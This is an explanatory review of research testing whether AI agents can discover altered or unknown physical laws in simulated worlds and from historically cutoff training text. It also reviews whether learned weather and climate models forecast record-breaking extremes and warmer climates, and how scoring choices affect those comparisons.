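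Researchers have tried two ways to keep a model from relying on a remembered formula. They change the laws of a simulated world so that the formula gives wrong answers, or they train the model only on text from before the formula was discovered.

### Twenty-two worlds with unusual physics

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 simulated worlds of moving particles. In one, the force between particles alternates between attraction and repulsion. In another, ten invisible particles pull on the visible ones. The researchers keep half of the worlds private so that future models can't learn the answers from the internet.

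An *agent*, here a language model that takes a series of actions and reads their results, gets up to 16 rounds in each world. In a round it can release test particles, choosing their starting positions and velocities and when to measure them. In many worlds it can also choose their masses or charges. The simulator returns the measurements with 5% noise. The agent can also propose a law with unknown constants and have a program fit the constants to the data so far. It learns from the opening prompt that the laws may differ from ours, but not how.

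At the end, the agent submits its law as runnable code, with up to five constants for the program to fit, and a short explanation in words. The researchers score the two separately:

- The code predicts the paths of new test particles. Its mean squared error, divided by the variance of the true paths, must be below 0.1.
- Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, compares the explanation with a marking scheme written by people. The score must be at least 0.9 out of 1.

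An agent passes a world only if it meets both conditions. Wiemann and colleagues gave 11 models five attempts at each world. The table shows the six models with the highest average explanation scores.

| Model | Average explanation score | Typical error | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
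| Qwen3.5 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% |

GPT-5.5 predicted more accurately than Opus 4.7 but passed fewer worlds, because its explanations failed more often. Scores on this test rise quickly. With five attempts, GPT-5.4 passed one world and its successor passed eight. Newer models have since replaced both leaders.

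Each score can produce a false failure. In a world with an ordinary inverse-square force, four of GPT-5.5's five programs contained the correct force but failed because one test particle passed straight through the source, where the formula divides by zero. One program sent the particle hundreds of units away.

The explanation score may also have failed a correct answer because it didn't name the underlying equation. One world's force comes from a *fractional Laplacian*, a modified form of the equation that links a field to its sources. Qwen3.5 described the force as an inverse-square law and received half marks, although its squared error was only 0.0005. In two dimensions, a fractional Laplacian of order one half gives exactly an inverse-square force with a constant of 1/(2π), or 0.159, and the agent's fitted constant was 0.17.

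### The world with an ether

The "ether" world contains a heavy anchor at the centre, 20 lighter particles circling it and five probes that the agent controls. Only the anchor attracts other particles, giving a particle at distance r an acceleration of about 7.96/r towards the centre. Space itself adds a constant acceleration to the north. The world's name refers to the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought filled all space.

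Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the 1/r force. It measured how stationary probes began to move and found that acceleration times distance was constant at 7.96. It then checked the circling particles. Acceleration on a circular orbit equals v²/r, so a pull of 7.96/r requires a speed of √7.96, or 2.82, at every distance. The particles moved at that speed. But the agent missed the northward drift and concluded that all 26 particles attract one another in proportion to their masses. Its explanation scored 4 out of 10, and its mean squared error was 18.7, so its predictions were typically off by about four units.

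Near the anchor, the pull can hide the drift. Suppose the drift is 0.05. At a distance of 2 the pull is 3.98, about 80 times as strong, and at a distance of 20 it is still eight times as strong. Yet over 20 units of time, a drift of 0.05 acting alone would move a particle 10 units. A pair of probes could have isolated it. If one starts at rest to the north of the anchor and the other at the same distance to the south, their northward accelerations are

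g − 7.96/r and g + 7.96/r,

where g is the drift. The sum is 2g, with no contribution from the anchor.

The mistake about which bodies attract is harder to detect, because it barely changes the predictions. The agent gave the anchor a mass of 10¹⁵ and the circling particles masses of 1, 2 and 4, so under its law the particles' pulls are too weak to notice. Ordinary test particles would never reveal the error, however far away they started. An intervention could, because the agent sets the masses of the probes. Its law implies that a probe with a mass of 10¹⁵ would pull as hard as the anchor, but in the simulated world that probe would attract nothing.

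Opus 4.7 did better here, and its explanation scores were high even when the researchers raised the noise to 50%. In a related world where space pushes everything outward, it identified the 1/r pull, the outward push, and the fact that only the anchor attracts.

### How much depends on the choice of experiments

An agent that chooses its own experiments also chooses its training range. Wiemann and colleagues describe two runs by Opus 4.7, differing only in random seed, in the world where the force changes direction. The force varies as cos(πt/2), so it falls by only about 5% in the first 0.2 units of time but reverses completely by t = 2. In one run, the agent noticed that the velocities oscillated, measured for longer and found the law. In the other, it guessed a constant 1/r force and then measured at shorter and shorter times, where a constant force can't be distinguished from the changing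 one. It became more confident even though its data became less informative.

To measure how much the choice of experiments mattered, the researchers also ran versions in which a program picked the starting conditions at random. Both leading models did better when they chose their own experiments. Opus 4.7 kept improving up to 16 rounds, while GPT-5.5's pass rate hardly changed after four. The open models did about as well either way, which suggests that they were not planning their experiments effectively.

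The researchers then used Opus 4.7 to classify, by main fault, the 50 runs in which the two leading models missed the error threshold on the public worlds. Poor choice of experiments was the main fault in eight of Opus 4.7's 30 failures but one of GPT-5.5's 20. GPT-5.5 more often failed to consider the right kind of law. These counts are rough because each run has a single label and Opus 4.7 classified its own failures.

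In the world with invisible particles, the agents in failed runs never proposed that unseen bodies were pulling on the probes, although Le Verrier had explained Uranus's orbit with an unseen planet. Opus 4.7 once measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could produce, and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. It has surely read about dark matter, but it did not apply the idea to its own data.

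Newer models also benefit from experiments when they already know the physics. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) tested agents on mechanical puzzles and let them run simulations before answering. A second model used earlier attempts to write advice for later ones. On the two hardest levels, models that answered immediately almost never succeeded. With experiments and advice, GPT-6 Astra solved 100% and 76% of the puzzles on those levels.

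### Altered versions of textbook laws

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) altered familiar laws on a larger scale, with 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. Under an altered law, for instance, gravity might weaken with a different power of distance. Each area has 27 tasks, one for each combination of three levels of equation difficulty, three versions of the law and three settings. In the simplest setting, the agent chooses inputs and receives the law's output directly. In the others, the law is one part of a larger system whose remaining equations the agent knows, so the agent has to infer the law from the system's behaviour.

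According to Paper Notes' summary of *NewtonBench*, GPT-5 found the right form of the law in 75.9% of tasks overall but in only 40.3% of those with complex systems. Stronger models did worse when they had tools for running code. Wiemann and colleagues report that slight measurement noise roughly halved performance. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to current models.

NewtonBench also has an error score, which adds one to the predicted and true values and compares their logarithms. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), which reran the tasks with newer models, gives the formula and notes that the scoring discards outliers. The score gives little weight to relative errors in small values. Predicting 2,000 when the true value is 1,000 adds an error of 0.69, but predicting 0.002 when the true value is 0.001 adds only 0.001, although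 both predictions are wrong by a factor of two. Discarding outliers could also hide a formula that diverges on a few inputs.

NewtonBench still gives the agent considerable help by supplying the relevant variables in advance, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out. Choosing variables is often a large part of finding a law, as it was for the exoplanets, where replacing a star's mass with its radius spoiled the extrapolation. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) lets researchers vary this kind of help by giving an agent more or less background knowledge about the same problem and comparing its results.

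### Exploration without a task

Agents in both DiscoverPhysics and NewtonBench know that there is a law to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, did not tell agents this. They put agents in a virtual room with balls and boxes and invited them to explore for up to 100 turns. The agents could push, throw and hold objects and build tools such as pendulums and scales. One of the 15 scenes had ordinary physics, and each of the others had a single altered law. In one altered scene, two balls rose into the air whenever they came close together.

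A run counts as a discovery only if the agent's report identifies the law, including its conditions and constants, and recorded experiments support every claim in the report. GPT-6 Astra met this standard in 16.7% of its runs in the altered scenes, and the other 11 models never did. GPT-6 Astra's claims were well supported in 97.6% of runs but usually incomplete. In one report, it established that certain red balls attract each other, but not how the attraction depends on distance or whether it applies to other red balls. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7% of runs, but each of its reports contained at least one claim that its experiments did not support.

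Noticing an anomaly was itself difficult. In one scene, a force drives a red ball north, and pushing or throwing any movable object switches the force off for ten counts of the clock. Both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the red ball start moving unexpectedly. GPT-6 Astra dropped its planned test, measured the delay and found the rule, while Gemini 3.7 Flash carried on with its plan.

When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue about the scene, its discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%. When they took away its ability to build tools, the rate fell to 4.8%. Raising the limit to 500 turns did not help, because the model still stopped after about 40, sometimes with questions unresolved.

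The ordinary scene was a check for false alarms. Across all 12 models, the judge rejected 36.1% of reports on it, either for claiming an altered law that did not exist or for explaining ordinary events without enough evidence. DeepSeek Flash, for example, attributed low friction to a grey floor tile because a ball travelled farther on it after an equal push. The ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference.

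### Models that have read nothing after 1900, 1913 or 1930

The second remedy keeps the real laws of nature but limits what the model has read. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. The training text for a third model, GPT-1900, ends at 1900, before most of quantum theory and all of relativity.

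So far, these models are too weak for a fair test. The table gives the scores that Luo and colleagues report on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Most have four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Text up to | Weights | ARC, easy questions | ARC, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
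| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of the gap comes from questions about things unknown at the time. Even so, if a model that guesses at school science fails to find relativity, that is little evidence about whether language models can find new mechanisms. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained only on historical text were far behind commercial models at composing their own answers, though they were the best at assigning high probability to authentic period answers.

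In their own, more modest tests, Levine and colleagues showed talkie examples of Python, a programming language created decades after its training cutoff, and asked it for new programs. It managed one-line programs and small changes to the examples. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing scientific discovery. It describes training a small model on texts that place the Earth at the centre of the universe, to see whether the model would move towards the Sun-centred view. The model sometimes produced fragments about a moving Earth but no coherent argument for one. A version without the extra training on these texts produced such statements more often, so they were probably not a response to problems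 in the Earth-centred theory.

### Leaks and hints

A date cutoff works only if it keeps out all later text, and some gets through easily. Despite filtering, talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Old books carry modern introductions, footnotes and library notices, and some catalogues give the wrong date. Modern software for reading scanned pages can also insert modern facts. The page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that the standard version of the model was trained on some text from after 1900, and *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* lists further training on physics texts from before 1905. By then, Planck had published his quantum hypothesis and Lorentz had published equations that special relativity also uses. GPT-1900 also has a stricter version, trained with physics texts only from before 1900.

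Luo and colleagues looked for leaks by measuring how well models predict descriptions of 2,344 historical events. The historical models predicted events after their cutoffs less well, while a modern model predicted events from all periods about equally well. This method would expose a large leak, but it would probably miss a few paragraphs about curved space, and those could be enough to spoil a test of relativity.

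Teaching a model to answer questions can also let in modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues used one modern language model to grade talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. Luo and colleagues avoided much of this by building each training answer only from words in a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of common function words. Reinforcement learning carries a similar risk, because a grader with knowledge of relativity can lead a model to the answer by rewarding promising ideas, even without any leaked text.

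Prompts can give away even more. If a prompt describes the failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion through the ether and asks what they imply about time, its writer has already chosen the evidence and the question. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) regard finding the right question as the main skill that AI systems for physics still lack. In the free-exploration study, a task and a clue raised GPT-6 Astra's discovery rate by about 70%, which gives a rough idea of how much a hint can matter.

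*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends testing systems on unsolved problems and recording the question, the available information and any human help before the answer is known. A system can't directly recall the answer to such a problem, but researchers have to wait for an experiment or a proof to show whether it was right.

### New mechanisms or familiar forms

An agent might find the law of an invented world by trying a list of ideas it already knows. Most of the public worlds in DiscoverPhysics use named ideas, such as screened forces, dark matter and extra dimensions, and Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds are unusual rather than truly novel. An experiment in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) supports this suspicion. Fourteen models studied how a solution absorbs light, under a hidden law that went beyond the published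 Beer–Lambert law. All 14 recovered the published form, but none found the complete hidden law.

An agent can predict accurately without recovering the full hidden law. In the same study, GPT-5.5 beat the reference score for fitting the rise of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere but recovered only the trend of the law. On a problem about how glass bends light, it recovered the full law but scored below the reference for fit. *EurekaBench* (2026) reports that agents predict more accurately than human scientists on its problems but draw much less scientific insight from the mechanisms they propose.

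The free-exploration scenes are better evidence of a general ability, because no textbook contains their laws and the agent could not have remembered them. In one scene, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided and changed back when they collided again. They might have been swapping colours, or each might have been flipping to the other colour regardless of what colour it hit. To distinguish these explanations, GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls, which would stay red if they swapped colours and turn blue if they flipped. Both stayed red, which supported swapping. But swapping and flipping are also familiar ideas, so the agent was still choosing among known forms.

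Much good science builds on existing mathematics. Planck found his radiation formula by adding two expressions he already had, and Einstein built general relativity with geometry that Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 1850s. Shalyt and colleagues rank inventing a new mathematical framework above discovering a new equation, and they list no example of an AI system inventing a framework. But noticing when no familiar form fits is a more basic requirement for finding mechanisms. In a DiscoverPhysics world with three hidden kinds of particle, one of which repels, all ten runs by the two best models failed, and each submitted a law with only one kind of particle. In one case, GPT-5.5 did not try a different kind of law even after its error stayed at the same high level through four fits in a row.

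## AI weather and climate models beyond the observed record

Researchers can check a proposed law of an invented world against the simulator at any time, but to test one against the real atmosphere they have to wait for the weather to occur. The forecasts people need most are also often of conditions that nobody has recorded.

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how air, heat and moisture move over time. It uses the equations of motion, plus approximate formulas for processes too small for the grid, such as individual clouds. A learned model replaces most or all of this with a neural network, which takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts its state, usually 6 to 24 hours later. To forecast further ahead, the model uses each prediction as the next input. Most of these networks train on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past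 weather from the European weather centre, ECMWF, which combines observations with an older version of its physics model.

Learned weather models need far less computing than physics models and are usually more accurate. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast, on 90% of 1,380 measures. But these measures mostly average over ordinary days. People design infrastructure and emergency plans around past weather, so they are least prepared for events beyond the record, when an early warning can save lives. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) notes that heat records on land are now broken several times as often as they would be in a stable climate. A physics model's equations still apply beyond the record, although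 its approximations for small processes may work less well there. A neural network's predictions beyond the record depend on its inductive bias.

### Storms left out of training, and rain seen elsewhere

One direct test is to remove known extremes from the training data and check whether the model can still predict them. Messori and colleagues describe an early version by Scher and Messori (2019), who used the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations for a simplified convection current. Their network reproduced the system almost perfectly after training on its full range of behaviour, but did very badly on any part left out of training.

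Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with real weather in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* A gray swan is a plausible extreme event that nobody has observed. They trained the model FourCastNet without strong tropical cyclones and tested it on Category 5 storms, the highest class. The model struggled to predict these storms, and the team concluded that such models can't extrapolate from weaker storms to stronger ones.

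GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's learned model, forecast Dubai's 2024 rainfall up to eight days ahead, even though it was roughly twice the regional maximum in the training data. In a follow-up study, Sun and colleagues (2026) attribute this apparent extrapolation to similar events in other regions of the training data, and call the transfer "translocation".

The two results are compatible. The Dubai forecast was a twofold extrapolation from Dubai's own history, but probably not from the whole planet's. Sun and colleagues removed the strong cyclones, so the model had no storms of that strength to learn from. A local record therefore tests extrapolation in strength only if nothing similar has happened elsewhere.

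An event can also be unprecedented in only some respects. In December 2022 a cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States, and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Learned models predicted the front's timing and position three to four days ahead better than the operational physics models, which moved it too slowly. But they did not reproduce the record-breaking temperature contrast across the front. Researchers who studied the event suspect that the learned models had picked up the typical speed of such fronts. If so, their better timing came from a learned pattern.

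StormGen, a different kind of model, did better on withheld storms. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) built it to generate hourly rainfall over southeast Texas from the first hours of a storm (*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*). They withheld the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, then generated 32 versions of each. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity.

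This result doesn't refute the finding about cyclones, because StormGen was instructed to produce a storm from an extreme class and did not have to predict one from the early rainfall. The researchers also defined the boundary by combinations of duration and intensity, so the test partly measures whether the model can recombine values it has already seen. The result does show that a learned model can generate realistic storms beyond such a boundary.

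Researchers can also create gray swans deliberately. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022). Their weather model produced a storm that turned towards the US East Coast like Hurricane Sandy (2012), with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Such storms are useful for planning, but there is no observed outcome to score them against.

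### Records that fell after training

In *Physics-Based Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested learned models on a much larger set of real events. For each place and month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, then looked for values in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. In 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. Each record is one grid point at one time, so a single heatwave can produce thousands.

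Zhang and colleagues compared HRES, a physics-based model, with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The learned models were mostly more accurate over all days, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events at nearly all lead times. The learned models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much, and their errors grew as the margin over the old record increased. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the learned models' limited ability to extrapolate.

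The growing error looks like that of the tanh network, whose output levelled off outside its training range. But selecting the days to score based on their outcomes can produce the same pattern, even in a forecast without that limit.

### How selection makes a perfect forecast look too low

Suppose the outcome is the sum of a signal that a forecaster can know in advance and noise that nobody can predict. Both are normally distributed around zero with a variance of 1. The best forecast of the mean is the signal.

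On days when the outcome is 4, about 2.8 standard deviations above average, the perfect forecast averages 2, because signal and noise have the same distribution and each contributes half on average. On days when the outcome is 6, the forecast averages 3. The shortfall grows from 2 to 3 although nothing limits how high the forecast can go. On days when the forecast is 2, the outcome also averages 2, so the forecast has no bias that anyone could have corrected in advance.

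The table compares this forecast with two others. One adds fresh noise to the signal, as a single run of a perfect simulator would. The other doubles the signal.

| Forecast | Average when the outcome is 4 | Mean squared error on those days | Mean squared error on all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal | 2 | 4.5 | 1 |
| The signal plus fresh noise | 2 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Twice the signal | 4 | 2 | 2 |

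Doubling the signal gives the best score on the extreme days but a worse score overall than the plain signal. Scoring only the days when an extreme occurred rewards forecasters for exaggerating, a problem statisticians call the *forecaster's dilemma*.

Van Velthoven and colleagues prove a more general version that does not assume normal distributions. In any given forecast situation, a perfect forecast of the mean is too low on average for outcomes above a threshold, and raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each give a single forecast and were trained to minimise an average error, which pushes their forecasts towards the middle of the possible outcomes. The pattern that Zhang and colleagues found is therefore expected even from models that extrapolate well.

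But selection alone doesn't explain why HRES did better on the records. In the table, a single run of a perfect simulator falls as far short as the signal does and has a larger error on the extreme days. Something else must have helped HRES, such as a tendency to forecast extremes too often or a closer match to the data that define the outcome. Later studies found evidence of both.

### Rankings that change with the score or the reference data

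The follow-up paper *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored the same forecasts in several ways. It covers 708 forecast start times in 2022 and lead times of one to ten days. The table gives the results for heat records.

| Model | Share of records missed | Share of forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast for each one observed |
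|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 46.9% | 65.1% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 69.9% | 49.8% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73.2% | 29.4% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 81.6% | 49.8% | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest heat records, but it forecast about 50% more heat records than occurred. When the researchers scored only the days with records, HRES generally came first for heat, cold and wind, as in the original study. When they used a squared error that also counts false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than every learned model at longer lead times.

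The second score also treats errors unequally, penalizing false alarms more than misses. The penalty is 1 if the forecast is one degree below the record and the outcome is one degree above it, but 3 if the forecast is one degree above and the outcome one degree below. A city that would rather prepare for ten heatwaves than miss one should not choose a model by this score. The researchers also separated how much information the forecasts contained from how well their values were calibrated. All four models had roughly similar information about the extremes, and the rankings differed mainly because of calibration.

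In June, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) had reached a related conclusion by recalibrating the forecasts first. The study converted each single forecast value into a range of outcomes with probabilities, assuming only that a higher forecast should not imply lower outcomes, and then scored these probabilities beyond various thresholds, including records. GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings. However, the conversion used the same 2020 data as the scoring, so the scores measure the forecasts' potential performance. A model whose temperatures are always too low can score well if it ranks the days correctly.

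The measured errors also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. Van Velthoven and colleagues returned to the 2020 forecasts, selected records using ERA5, and measured the errors on those cases against both ERA5 and the operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. The table gives root-mean-square errors for forecasts two days ahead.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against operational analysis (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against operational analysis (m/s) |
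|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, HRES ranks last when scored against ERA5 and first when scored against the operational analysis. Cold records show the same reversal. Each kind of model does best against the data closest to its own, so this comparison provides little evidence about extrapolation.

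HRES is ahead on wind against both ERA5 and the operational analysis, so its lead is harder to dismiss. Selection may still contribute to that lead, because HRES forecast 4,438 wind records and the learned models only 1,096 to 1,344, while ERA5 contained 2,676. When HRES and a learned model both forecast a wind record, the learned model was more accurate against ERA5, and neither kind of model was consistently ahead against the operational analysis.

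### Ensembles and their probabilities

A forecast of the mean can stay below the old record even when there is a one-in-five chance of breaking it. A fairer test uses the probability the model assigned to a new record. An *ensemble* is a set of many forecasts, and the share of them above the old record estimates this probability.

Researchers judge such probabilities with *proper scores*, which are best on average for a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. The simplest is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If a record has a 1% chance every day, a forecaster who always says 1% averages 0.0099, and one who always says 50% averages 0.25. If only record days were scored, they would average 0.98 and 0.25, so the forecaster who exaggerates would get the better score.

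To include the size of the event, researchers use the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score,

∫ᵤ^∞ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz,

where u is the threshold, x is the outcome and F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z. The term 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. The score adds up Brier scores for every level above the threshold. It covers all days, so both misses and false alarms count.

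*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two learned ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, on heat over land in 2022. For forecasts made three days ahead, their Brier scores for records were 24% and 21% better than those of ECMWF's physics ensemble. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

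A simple correction could remove the errors that caused much of that gap. When the researchers corrected the physics ensemble using its errors from 2018 and 2019, it missed only 9% to 16% of records in this way. Its Brier score improved by 14% but was still worse than those of the learned models.

The choice of reference data again affected the result. The operational analysis contained 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, the learned models lost most of their advantage, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score three days ahead. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, a more independent check, WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than the physics ensemble at three days and 19% better at three and a half. Wessel and colleagues say their results show that any limits on extrapolation don't currently make these learned ensembles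 worse than the physics ensemble at forecasting record heat, but don't rule out such limits.

Van Velthoven and colleagues looked further beyond the record by comparing four learned ensembles with the physics ensemble in 2022. They measured each record's margin in standard deviations of the local yearly extremes. The table shows the range of improvements in the threshold-weighted score, measured against ERA5.

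| | Threshold at the old record | Threshold two standard deviations beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days ahead | 18.0% to 34.4% | 55.1% to 61.7% |
| Heat, 10 days ahead | 1.9% to 10.1% | 26.0% to 45.8% |
| Cold, 2 days ahead | 33.7% to 40.6% | 20.0% to 41.5% |

In wind forecasts two days ahead, three of the four models were 16% to 19% better than the physics ensemble at the old record. In forecasts ten days ahead, at two standard deviations beyond the record, two of these three were about 5% worse than the ensemble. The fourth model, a small version of GenCast, was worse throughout.

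The large gains for extreme heat are weaker evidence of extrapolation than they look. Only 28 cases lay two standard deviations beyond the record. In two-day forecasts, the physics ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, and the learned models gained mainly by avoiding these false alarms. A model that could never predict such heat would avoid them too. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the physics ensemble's, as measured by a score for the whole forecast distribution.

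The result for cold is better evidence. In the 203 cases that far beyond the record, all four learned ensembles had lower threshold-weighted scores than the physics ensemble two days ahead. WeatherNext 2 scored 0.38 °C, compared with 0.74 °C for the physics ensemble.

Tropical cyclones show a similar split between position and strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues studied 178 of them in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). FGN, the design behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for the storm's position than the physics ensemble in about 90% of 41 storms from 2025, but its peak winds were still too weak. After the researchers adjusted for errors in wind and pressure separately, the learned models reproduced the way wind strengthens as central pressure falls. This is a sign of physical consistency, because FGN's training scored each variable separately and did not directly force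 it to learn this link. However, the training data contained strong cyclones with the same relationship.

Messori and colleagues, who reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies in November 2026, still found that physics models generally do better on record-breaking events. They left out preprints, and only a handful of the studies they reviewed dealt explicitly with records, nearly all using single forecasts rather than ensembles. For heat and cold, the ensemble results are now stronger evidence. For wind and the peak strength of storms, learned models have remained weak in several kinds of test. But all the global comparisons use local records, so they can't distinguish a model that extrapolates to stronger events than it was trained on from one that applies what it learned from similar weather elsewhere.

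### Accurate forecasts without the butterfly effect

Researchers can also test whether a learned model responds to changes as the atmosphere does. In the atmosphere, errors in small, fast motions grow rapidly and spread to larger motions. Successive reductions in the initial error therefore extend the forecast by less and less. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weather.

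In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the starting state of several models by different amounts and measured how the forecasts spread apart. With large changes, learned and physics models behaved alike. With tiny changes, the spread in the physics models grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, while in the learned models it kept growing at the same slow rate. Such steady growth sets no fixed limit on prediction. If errors always took three days to grow tenfold, for example, an initial error 1,000 times smaller would add nine days of useful forecast.

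The researchers then trained networks to run the weather backwards. Physics models quickly fail when run backwards because friction and mixing erase differences, and reversing these processes makes tiny errors grow rapidly. A network trained on ERA5 made useful predictions 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future, so its version of the atmosphere was much easier to reverse than the real one.

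Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities to training data that leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, by training networks of identical design on data with different amounts of detail. Networks trained on only the slow variables at widely spaced times forecast well, ran backwards well and showed no butterfly effect. In networks trained on all the variables at every time step, small errors grew quickly and backward runs blew up, as they should, but the forecast error for the slow variables was about seven times larger.

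Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. The version that advances 24 hours at a time makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days but lacks the butterfly effect, while the version that advances one hour at a time shows something like the effect but is useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison alone would be weak evidence, because the one-hour version makes 24 times as many predictions per day, and each can add an error. The Lorenz 96 experiment helps to rule out these added errors as the main cause of the fast error growth, because networks trained without the fast variables generally lacked the butterfly effect even at the shortest time step.

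Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose that the networks learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without inheriting the small motions' rapid error growth. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to mechanism here, because leaving out part of the mechanism improved the forecasts. The researchers cite other tests in which learned models reproduced aspects of atmospheric dynamics, and they do not conclude that the models merely replay weather like a video. They are more worried about climate models, where the missing motions may affect the results.

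### Oceans two and four degrees warmer

A climate emulator is a learned model that simulates years or decades of weather to reproduce its statistics. Researchers can check it against past observations, but none exist for the warmer climates people most want it to predict. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) therefore calls good performance on the historical climate a necessary but insufficient test.

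*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models from six groups. The models were trained on ERA5 data up to 2014 and then simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, given observed sea temperatures and sea ice. ACE2.1, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is fully learned, while Google's NeuralGCM keeps a physics-based solver for the large-scale flow and learns the rest.

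The models reproduced the historical climate about as well as a conventional physics model, but some underestimated the warming. In the ten years after the training period, NeuralGCM matched the higher temperatures more closely than ACE2.1, which had also reproduced the trend poorly within the training period. A model could therefore match the average climate well and still respond wrongly to even a small, gradual change.

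The researchers also asked for runs with the ocean surface uniformly 2 °C or 4 °C warmer, and the models' predictions diverged from one another. No observations can show which is right, so physics-based climate models have to serve as the reference. These models have errors too, but their equations for the conservation of energy and the movement of air do not come from the historical record.

These runs involve both transfer and extrapolation in strength. Mid-latitude water warmed by 4 °C resembles water already found nearer the equator, but the warmest tropical seas become warmer than any in the training data.

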